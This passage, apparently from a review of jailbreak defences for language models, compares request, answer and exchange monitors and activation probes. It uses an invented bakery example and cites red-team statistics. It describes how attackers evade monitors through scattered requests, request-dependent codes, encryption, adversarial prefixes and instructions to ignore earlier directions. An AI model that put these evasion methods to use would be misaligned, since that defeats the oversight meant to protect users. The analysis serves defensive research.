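$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $a = 0.8$, the vote stops 99.4% of attacks. With $a = 0.3$ it stops only 15%, fewer than a single altered copy would. Voting amplifies whatever usually happens to one copy, so it helps only if the changes usually break the attack. To calculate $a$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a probabilistic guarantee. Neither approach helps much against the dying baker prompt, because its story still makes sense with typos.

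SmoothLLM is only partly a way of judging requests. It alters the request but bases its verdict on the model's answers, and Wang and colleagues class it with the defences that act after the model has answered. The model may therefore write several harmful answers before the vote, whereas judging only the request can stop an attack before anything harmful exists. SmoothLLM also needs a way to recognise harmful answers, and the original version searches for keywords.

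Random typos make harmless requests harder to answer too. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typos with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites that keep the meaning, and again takes a vote. Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which ChatGPT paraphrased the request once and the guarded model answered the paraphrase. Both methods assume that rewriting preserves a harmless request but destroys an attack. This is plausible when the attack depends on an exact string of characters, but a good paraphrase will also preserve an attack that depends on meaning.

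### Learning what attacks look like

Developers can train a prompt classifier without a theory of what makes an attack work. They give it examples of harmful and harmless requests, and it learns to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues describe many such classifiers, some small enough to run on every request with little compute. Trained classifiers depend on new attacks having something in common with old ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) bases part of a new prompt's score on its similarity to the three closest jailbreaks in a database, while other classifiers make the comparison less directly.

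Developers can widen the range of training examples. For their input classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it invent new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns. They advise checking that the invented attacks get harmful answers from a model without safeguards, since poor examples can make the classifier worse. Developers would need to run experiments to learn how well such training works against techniques that nobody has listed.

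Large language models can also judge a request without special training. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024), the guarded model first states the essential intention of the user's query, then uses that statement when it answers. For the story about the dying baker, the first step should produce something like "the user wants the secret recipe", which is much easier to refuse than the story.

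*SelfDefend* (2024) uses a second model to judge the request while the guarded model is already working on an answer. The system releases the answer only if the second model finds nothing wrong. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part or intention. Running the two models in parallel reduces the delay, although the guarded model may write a harmful answer that nobody sees.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an analyser that reads the whole conversation, because an intention may emerge only gradually. The analyser has instructions to ignore surface patterns, since honest users sometimes write in ways that resemble a jailbreak. It judges each request several times, and if the judgements are closely split, it reconsiders the request with the competing arguments.

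These methods assume that the text contains the real intention and that the model can analyse the text without obeying it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) describes a case where the second assumption fails. The defence instructed the model to identify the intention behind a query, but the query instructed it to disregard earlier directions and play a character without rules, and the model obeyed the query. Using a separate model for the analysis limits the damage, because an attacker then has to mislead both that model and the guarded one with the same text.

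### Requests that set up a code

Sharma and colleagues used their input classifier to catch requests for coded answers because their output classifier couldn't recognise such answers. They trained the input classifier on attempts to agree on a code and on any other request for an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the request.

Suppose a customer tells a bakery's chatbot to call each secret ingredient by a day of the week, and the chatbot writes "Fold Tuesday gently into Wednesday". Another customer, playing a harmless word game, could get the same sentence. A monitor that sees only the output has to give both answers the same score. More training can't help, because only the requests distinguish the two cases.

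The input classifier can act without decoding anything, as soon as the customer proposes the code and before the chatbot names any ingredients. The rule probably also blocks some innocent word games. The rule isn't needed for every disguise, because some encodings are public. As Cunningham and colleagues note, an answer in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, can be understood without the request.

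In Anthropic's tests on a sample of red-team prompts (attacks by people the company had invited to break the system), adding the input classifier stopped most of the attacks that the model's own training had not stopped. Attackers have since found ways around it, for instance by scattering pieces of a request through a computer program for the model to reassemble. Cunningham and colleagues later found that their standard input classifier also worked well as an exchange monitor, without special training for that role.

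### The request does not settle the answer

A serious objection to all of these methods is that the same request can lead to very different answers. The guarded model may refuse, answer vaguely, or give full instructions, and only full instructions do much harm. Pratap and colleagues sent the same 100 jailbreak prompts to six open models without any added defence. Four models refused all of them, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24, and IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56. An input monitor that flagged every prompt would have prevented 56 harmful answers from Granite and none from the four models that refused every prompt.

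Even a model that does not refuse may give little harmful help. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of their red-team prompts to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% of the attempts obtained detailed harmful help. The researchers think the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so the model answered milder questions than the ones the attackers cared about.

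But a provider doesn't have to know the outcome to judge the risk. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the guarded model gives a harmful answer to request $x$. This probability is what an attacker tries to raise, in Wang and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak, and an input monitor can try to estimate it. Say a leaked recipe costs the bakery £10,000 and turning away a harmless request costs it £5. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever

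$$10{,}000 \cdot r(x) > 5 \cdot (1 - r(x)),$$

which means whenever the risk is above about 0.05%. The 100 prompts are far above that level for Phi-4 and Granite. They may be above it for the other four models too, since 100 refusals in a row are compatible with a true risk of up to about 3%. Blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway also costs the user very little, so many of the flags that look like mistakes when the answer is the ground truth are cheap ones.

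An input monitor makes a serious mistake when it blocks a request that sounds dangerous but would have received a safe and useful answer. For example, a food writer who asks what makes the secret cake so special could get a friendly paragraph about its history, but not if the monitor blocks the question. The estimate of $r(x)$ also applies only to a particular model, so the provider has to check it again after an update. Even a monitor that judged users' intentions perfectly would let through an innocent question about moist cakes that leads the model to reveal the recipe by mistake.

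## The case for judging the request and the answer together

A provider can run both an input monitor and an output monitor, as Anthropic did in its first system. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that got past both monitors. Attackers scattered a request through harmless text, or they had the model write a coded answer, which sometimes made sense only when read with the request. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic attributed part of the failure to judging requests and answers separately when the attacks relied on a hidden link between them.

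### Two ways past separate monitors

Suppose a customer pastes a long delivery log into the bakery's chatbot and asks it to pick out certain words and answer the question they form. The question asks for the secret recipe, but it isn't written out as a sentence anywhere, so the input monitor receives only an ordinary log and an odd instruction. The output monitor would still stop the recipe if the chatbot wrote it in plain words, so the customer also asks for a disguised answer. The customer can hide that instruction from the input monitor by scattering it through the log too.

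A coded answer can get past separate checks on the request and the answer, even when the request hides nothing. Suppose two customers, Anna and Ben, each ask for a cake recipe written as a puzzle for a children's party. Each supplies a list that uses weekdays as code names for common baking ingredients. On Anna's list, Monday is vanilla and Thursday is cardamom, one of the secret ingredients. Ben's list has these two swapped. The chatbot might tell either of them to fold in Monday or to fold in Thursday.

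| | "Fold in Monday" | "Fold in Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's list (Thursday is cardamom) | Harmless | Leak |
| Ben's list (Monday is cardamom) | Leak | Harmless |

Separate monitors for the request and the answer block an exchange if either one flags its half. To stop the leak to Anna, they have to flag her list or the words "Fold in Thursday". Flagging her list also blocks the harmless answer to Anna, and flagging the words also blocks the harmless answer to Ben. Better training or different thresholds can't fix this, because the leak depends on the combination of the list and the answer. A monitor that reads both can look up Thursday in the list.

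Anthropic's earlier approach, which flagged requests that set up a code, would stop both leaks but would also block the two harmless puzzles. It works only if the monitor recognises the code when the user proposes it, and users don't have to propose it openly. Some of the attacks Cunningham and colleagues saw used metaphors and riddles.

### A reversible code keeps the meaning

The general argument is older than these attacks. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that reads only the answer and tries to judge what it means. The paper assumes that the model can apply a reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its answer when a user explains how. It also assumes that if a text is forbidden, the transformed text is forbidden too for any reader who knows how to reverse the transformation, because that reader gets the same information from it.

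If the filter doesn't know which transformations the reader can reverse, it follows that

$$P = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n,$$

so the filter has to forbid everything or allow everything. A simplified version of the proof goes as follows. Suppose the filter allows a text $a$ and forbids a text $b$. Some reversible transformation swaps $a$ with $b$ and leaves every other text alone. The model could have started with $b$ and applied this transformation, in which case the filter sees $a$. A reader who knows the transformation recovers $b$, so the filter should have forbidden $a$. The same reasoning applies to every other text that the filter allows, so as soon as it forbids one text it has to forbid them all.

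This argument also covers codes that pose no practical threat. For example, a customer who wants "We open at nine" ($a$) to stand for the secret recipe ($b$) has to know the recipe already. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and so need a code that works on any text, like shifting every letter by a few places. Such codes tend to produce gibberish, which a filter can block without understanding it. The weekday code is more dangerous because its sentences look normal and the customer only has to guess which ingredients might come up.

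The assumption that models can apply any encoding was also optimistic in 2023, when they often made mistakes in such tasks. But Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, can use a program to do the encoding.

Their argument depends on the filter not having the key. They concede that the strict result doesn't cover methods that read the request and the answer together. An ordinary guarded model has no private channel to the attacker, so whatever it needs in order to write in code must be either common knowledge or somewhere in the conversation. An exchange monitor therefore receives the key along with the coded answer. (This fails if the model itself cooperates in hiding meaning, for example because somebody has fine-tuned it on a secret code.)

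A monitor with the same information as the model may still be unable to use it. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a separate private key can decrypt it. If a user supplied a public key and the model encrypted its answer with it, the monitor would have the entire exchange but could not decrypt the answer. It could still detect that the user had requested and received an encrypted answer, and the provider could block all such exchanges, but that would also block people with honest reasons for encrypting text. The impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues for answers whose harm is hard to recognise also covers filters that check both the request and the answer.

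Glukhov and colleagues also argue from Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. A request can contain instructions that amount to a program, such as one for assembling a question from scattered pieces, and in general the only way to learn what they produce is to carry them out. The theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but people who try to detect computer viruses have the same difficulty in practice. An exchange monitor avoids part of the problem because the guarded model carries out the instructions and the monitor reads the result.

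### What hiding costs the attacker

Codes and scattered requests make the model's task harder, so even an attack that gets past the monitors may produce poor answers. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

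The loss is larger than it looks, because the questions have four options each and guessing scores 25%. Opus 4 beat guessing by 49 points, but it kept about 7 of those points under one attack and 24 under the other. An attacker who got harmful help as degraded as in the first case would have little reason to trust it. But the gap between the two results suggests that a better-designed attack could lose less, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. Both attacks scattered the request and disguised the answer, but neither used a disguise that depends on the request, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy would be lost with something like the weekday code.

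Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on a range of Claude models. The table shows some of the results on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Correct without a jailbreak | Correct on average under the jailbreaks | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
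| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did better under these jailbreaks than Opus 4.5 did without any. Much of the improvement comes from decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and a model's accuracy closely tracked its success at decoding.

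The setup favoured the attacker in some ways. For every jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. In five of the ten, the model first reasoned about the coded question, then chose its answer in response to an uncoded message. Only eight of the 28 jailbreaks also had the model disguise what it wrote. The average loss may therefore understate the loss when the model writes a long answer entirely in code.

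A preliminary test on longer tasks supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training a set of open-ended biology tasks that required searching, using tools and delegating work to other agents. With the original jailbreaks, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers then told it to write in cipher throughout, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Across nine jailbreaks, including four without ciphers, its score fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions.

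Zhu and colleagues expect the loss to keep shrinking as models improve, and advise developers not to count on it when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right for questions and answers. After the move from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the 2025 hope that hidden answers would usually be poor no longer holds, so the monitor has to be able to read coded answers.

### From labeled pairs to transcripts

The idea of judging a question and its answer as one unit goes back at least to *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models. Moderation tools at the time mostly scored each message separately for toxicity. *BeaverTails* instead labeled each pair by whether the answer defused the risk in the question, so a worrying question with a responsible answer counted as harmless.

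Later that year, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version of Meta's classifier. It treated judging a user's request and judging a model's answer as different tasks, since users mostly ask for information and models provide it. The same classifier does both, depending on how its instructions are worded. When it judges an answer, it reads the conversation that led to it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should pass the question and flag the answer as help with planning a crime.

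Meta's red team trained Llama Guard on about 14,000 prompts and responses, labeling each prompt separately from its response. The prompts came from an existing dataset, and the responses came from a Llama model and included both cooperative answers and refusals. A classifier trained this way learns to tell a harmful answer from a refusal, but no part of the procedure targeted coded answers.

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the problem as small as they could by trying only to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb. People judged which attacks had succeeded, because an automatic judge could itself have been used as the filter, which would then have scored perfectly by definition.

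Their monitor, a transcript classifier, works in three steps. A program copies the request and the answer into a transcript, puts everything in capitals, and encloses it in tags with random identifiers, so that the monitor can't easily mistake the text inside for instructions. GPT-4o then reasons through a checklist covering whether the user is trying to manipulate the monitor, whether the request is dangerous, and whether the answer gives dangerous help by accident. Finally, another program reads the completed checklist and blocks the answer if any item is marked yes. It also blocks the answer if the checklist departs from the required format, since that may mean the transcript has confused the monitor.

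The researchers invited people to break the system on a public website. Participants found six viable attacks in over 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these attacks to improve the checklist. An automated attacker then made thousands of attempts. In the sample that the researchers checked by hand, the monitor caught every truly harmful answer.

But one jailbreak from an existing collection of 321 broke the monitor every time. The researchers rated each classifier by the share of harmless instructions it would have to refuse in order to stop all the successful attacks they had found. Most classifiers can lower their threshold to catch one more attack, but the monitor's checklist gives only a yes or a no. The only way to stop this jailbreak was to refuse everything, so the monitor's rating on that collection was 100%, compared with 0.12% on the four other kinds of attack. Llama Guard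 2 caught the whole collection, but would have had to refuse between 6% and 38% of harmless instructions to stop the other attacks. It also reads both the request and the answer, so access to both was not enough to do well on every kind of attack.

### The attacker's words reach the monitor

A monitor that reads the request is reading text the attacker wrote, which can include messages addressed to the monitor, such as a false claim that somebody has already approved the exchange. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, argue that a check is harder to defeat if it reads the answer in a separate context, because the attacker's text isn't there to influence it. In their system, the guarded model first receives the request with warnings added around it. It then rereads its answer in a new context,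 without the request, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds harm.

An attacking model had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful tasks. It succeeded on 74.3% of them against the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B without defences, on 56.7% when the defence only marked the request as untrusted text, and on 45.0% against the full system. The check on the answer helped but was far from sufficient. The experiment doesn't settle whether the check should see the request, because the researchers never tested a version that did. They acknowledge that an attacker can still ask for the answer in a form the check doesn't recognise, which is the weakness exchange monitors are meant to fix.

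Hiding the request from the monitor doesn't fully keep out the attacker's words, because the attacker can get the model to repeat them. Wang, Hughes and colleagues wrote a prompt that had the guarded model format its answer to mislead the classifier. One classifier they tested was GPT-4o reading only the answer. It had held up well against their other attacks, but to stop this one it would have had to refuse every harmless instruction. Their transcript classifier, which also read the request, stopped the attack easily, though probably more because of its random tags and strict format than because it could read the request.

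A provider could get some of the benefits of each approach by running an exchange monitor and an output monitor together. An attacker would then have to mislead the exchange monitor with the request and also get the answer past the output monitor, which doesn't see the request. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler design of an exchange monitor alone.

### Rereading the growing answer

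Their exchange classifier rescores the whole exchange with each new batch of tokens. It stores its earlier computations, so it only has to process the new text.

Suppose the chatbot is about to give Anna the secret recipe in her weekday code, where Tuesday means butter, Wednesday means sugar and Friday means eggs. Both monitors stop the answer if the score reaches 0.8. The scores are invented.

| Text so far | Output monitor | Exchange monitor |
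|---|---|---|
| Anna's request | – | 0.30 |
| Cream Tuesday with Wednesday, | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| beat in four Fridays, | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| and fold in Thursday | 0.03 | 0.90, stop |

The request raises the exchange monitor's score only slightly, because many harmless puzzles start the same way. The next two phrases decode to ingredients found in any sponge cake, so they hardly change the score. Only "Thursday" identifies the recipe, and a monitor needs the list to detect this.

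The later scores also give the monitor another chance to catch a scattered request. To answer the question hidden in the delivery log, the model usually has to put the pieces together first, and it often does so in the answer itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers they had already trained their input classifiers to block, so the monitor can detect the attack a few words into the answer. Detection would be harder if the model assembled the question without writing it out.

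Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much seeing the answer helps a monitor in ordinary, uncoded exchanges. They collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers complied with a harmful request. The researchers trained five classifiers on the pairs, then tested each with and without the answer.

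Each classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random flagging would score about 0.04. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 when given only the prompt, and between 0.65 and 0.71 when also given the answer. The fifth, a version of Llama Guard, went from 0.05 to 0.89. Part of the difference comes from the test's design, since all five classifiers were trained with answers and might have scored higher on prompts alone if they had been trained that way.

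With only the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores. This supports checking an answer while it is being generated, at least when the attacker isn't trying to delay the harmful part. Mishra and colleagues showed what a classifier gains from seeing the answer as well as the request, but they did not test any classifier on the answer alone. Their results therefore don't show whether exchange monitors, which also see the request, do better than output monitors.

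### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

The most direct test of whether an exchange monitor beats separate monitors for requests and answers comes from Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight. As described earlier, an answer is harmful if it earns at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards.

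| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |

Anthropic summarised this as cutting successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. The rate did fall by that much, but the counts are so small that chance could easily explain it. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of the exchange classifier's, and the expected number there would be 3.7. The probability of seeing two or fewer is

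$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k} (0.245)^k (0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25.$$

A difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would appear about one time in four even if it were no better than the older system. The 95% confidence interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about one-twentieth to about twice the older system's rate. The calculation assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one tester found several related ones.

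We can learn even less from the attacks that worked on all eight questions. Their rates were nearly the same, at four in 695,000 queries and one in 226,000. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack, and the testers reported their own hours.

The two systems also used different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier tests suggested that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. The difference could still have affected the result in either direction, since a stronger model may refuse more attacks but may also be better at following a complicated code.

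The difference in classifier size is harder to dismiss. The older system used a small internal model to read the answers. Anthropic built the exchange classifier from the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which made the new system about 50% more expensive to run. A larger model might have caught more harmful answers even without seeing the requests. Testing a classifier of the same size on answers alone would have separated the two effects.

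Even the query counts depend partly on the classifiers. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, the researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A classifier that refuses more often therefore has more users' queries counted, which lowers its rate of vulnerabilities per query.

None of this is evidence against exchange monitors, and later systems that Anthropic built on the same idea had rates as low or lower. But the better reason to prefer exchange monitors is still the one in Anna and Ben's table, that some leaks can't be distinguished from harmless answers without seeing the request.

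Zhu and colleagues tested codes against an exchange classifier more directly. They applied their jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts and scored the resulting exchanges with the classifier that Anthropic was using at the time. Most of the jailbreaks, including most of the ciphers, almost never got through. A few complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its ability when using them. Any exchange the classifier didn't block counted as getting through, so some of these successes may have been answers too garbled to be useful.

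The jailbreak that did best against this classifier puts a string of text before the request instead of using a code. An automated search finds a string that lowers the classifier's score. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability.

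## The case for reading the model's internal activations

An exchange monitor has the key to a coded answer, but it still has to decode the answer itself. Some of the complex ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tried often got past Anthropic's exchange classifier, and the guarded models could still use them with some loss of accuracy. Anthropic builds its classifiers from smaller models than the ones they guard, so a classifier may fail to understand a disguise that the guarded model can understand.

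The argument for activation probes is that the guarded model has to interpret a disguised request in order to answer it. When the bakery's chatbot tells Anna to "fold in Thursday", it uses that word because her list pairs Thursday with cardamom, an ingredient in the secret recipe. The answer doesn't show this connection, but the chatbot's activations probably contain it when it writes the answer. A probe that could find the connection there wouldn't have to decode the answer.

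### What the argument assumes

The model has to represent the hidden meaning in its activations, even if it never writes that meaning down. There is good evidence that models can do this in other situations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translated activations into readable text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. Probes that look for misbehaving AI agents rely on the same idea, and are the first layer of internal monitoring in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). But a model can carry out some instructions without representing what they are about. If a customer gets the chatbot to run a program that encodes a recipe file the chatbot has never opened, the activations may contain nothing about the cardamom in the recipe.

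The probe also has to recognise the meaning. It learns from example conversations, so it can recognise a new disguise only if the resulting activations resemble those from the examples. Dang and colleagues projected the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into three dimensions and found that seven families of jailbreaks occupied different regions, some of which overlapped with the region for harmless requests. Three dimensions leave out most of the information, and the researchers say their projections don't establish whether the families share a direction of harm. Still, the projections are a reason to doubt that a probe trained on some jailbreaks will recognise the rest.

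The activations also have to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones on the same subject. A pastry student's question about cardamom may produce many of the same activations as Anna's, and a probe that responds to the subject would flag both.

Finally, attackers choose the words that produce the activations, so they can look for wording that hides the harm from the probe. The case for reading activations is strongest if such wording also stops the model from understanding the request, but that isn't guaranteed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) warned that probes might even hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because the probes are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

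### Scoring a token

A linear probe, the simplest kind, applies the formula given earlier at every token $t$. It computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $z_t = w^\top h_t + b$, called a logit, and converts it to a score, $p_t = \sigma(z_t) = 1/(1 + e^{-z_t})$.

Suppose the chatbot had only two activations per token, one that is high when the text concerns ingredients and one that is high when it concerns something confidential. Suppose also that their weights are 3 and 4, and the constant is −5. A token about ordinary flour, with activations of 1 and 0, gets a logit of −2 and a score of 0.12. A token about the secret cardamom, with activations of 1 and 1, gets a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88. Real activations rarely have such clear meanings, and each layer has thousands of them, so developers find the weights by training on labeled examples. This training doesn't change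 the guarded model.

Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into a single list. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has about 188,000 weights, whereas even a small language model has billions.

The score of a single token is unreliable, so during training the researchers average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

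Averaging the probe's logits over 16 tokens can keep one high-scoring harmless token from stopping the answer. If that token gets a logit of 6 and the 15 before it get −2, its own score is nearly 1, but the average logit is −1.5, which gives a score of only 0.18. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 2 still score 0.88. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average, so it stores only one number.

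### Why a harmless opening should keep a low score

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score unfinished ones. Two answers might both begin "Cream the butter with the sugar". One then adds the secret cardamom and is labelled harmful, while the other adds flour and is labelled harmless. The basic training of Anthropic's streaming output classifier compares every score with the label. Training the probe this way would push its score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing secret has appeared yet and a high score could stop the harmless answer.

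Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If $c$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge 16} a_t \, \mathrm{BCE}\big(c, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j \ge 16} e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}.$$

The weights $a_t$ add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. The table applies the formula to the harmful answer, with each phrase counted as one position and with invented logits.

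| Phrase | Logit | Score | Loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream the butter | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| with the sugar, | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| then fold in the cardamom | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.048 |

An unweighted average of the three losses would be 2.7, and almost all of that would be a penalty for correctly giving the opening a low score. The weighted total is only 0.06, so training does little to raise that score.

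In a harmless answer, the same weights increase the penalty for a false alarm. If the logits were −4, 3 and −4, the middle phrase would receive nearly all the weight and the loss would be 3.0, compared with 1.0 for an unweighted average. The larger penalty suits a monitor that stops an answer at the first high score.

In the researchers' tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than Anthropic's earlier method for training its streaming output classifier, which blended in the highest score so far.

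### A probe against two text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two separate exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' work had appeared in the training data.

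The probe let through fewer successful attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Its attack success rate was about 1.4% when it used all of Sonnet 4's layers, and higher whenever it used fewer. Its recall may have been below 98.6%, because some of the attempts might have failed without any monitor. The researchers also point out that the attack success rate may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even if the user could already have read something harmful.

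The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, possibly because it responds partly to the subject. Equal refusal rates on WildChat don't contradict this result, since few ordinary conversations resemble questions about dangerous chemistry.

An earlier experiment suggests why such a simple classifier can compete with a language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model to recognise requests about biological weapons. The resulting classifier did about as well as a separate, fully trained one a quarter of the large model's size. On data like its training data, it had done worse than fully trained models with similar test results, so its advantage was in handling unfamiliar examples. The researchers think this advantage came from the larger underlying model. If so, probes may work well because they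 use a large model's internal representation of the text, whether or not that model also has to answer the request.

### Different mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 attacks. If they miss the same 10, running both catches no more attacks than running one. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack on average gets past both. A provider choosing a second monitor should therefore consider which attacks it misses as well as how many.

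Cunningham and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the red-team exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did. The researchers then combined monitors in pairs by averaging their logits. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku 4.5 classifier reduced the attack success rate a little, and adding the probe reduced it far more. They chose the weights for the averages on the test data, which makes the results look better, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

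This is good evidence that a probe adds something to a text classifier, but weaker evidence that the probe detects meanings disguised in the text. Both text classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so they may share weaknesses that a linear probe on another model lacks. Testing a probe on a model that only read the exchange, without answering it, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Long prompts and unfamiliar conversations

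The simplest probes average their scores over the whole text, so a short harmful passage may barely change the result for a long text. Suppose a customer hides a 100-token harmful request in a log of 900,000 tokens. If the request's tokens have logits of 5 and all the others have logits of −3, the overall average is −2.999, compared with −3 without the request. An exponential moving average that gives the newest token half the weight rises from −3 to 4 within three tokens of the request, and the probe can use the moving average's highest value as its score. With this change, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' probe went from performing worse than their smallest text classifier to performing between their second and third smallest.

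However, as with any monitor that scores a conversation many times, the highest score is more likely to cause a false alarm when the text is longer.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both problems at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look much like requests from people defending computers. Their probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only for the user's input.

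The researchers trained the probes on short attack requests, conversations that gradually turn malicious, harmless counterparts to both, and ordinary traffic. They kept three other kinds of data out of training and used them only for testing. The first was short requests surrounded by code, with the harmless cases averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The second was attack requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks. The third was attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories, and the researchers checked that these still drew harmful answers.

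The table compares four of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to classify the same prompts. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The windowed version takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest.

| | Linear probe, plain average | Linear probe, moving average | Attention probe | Windowed attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
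|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
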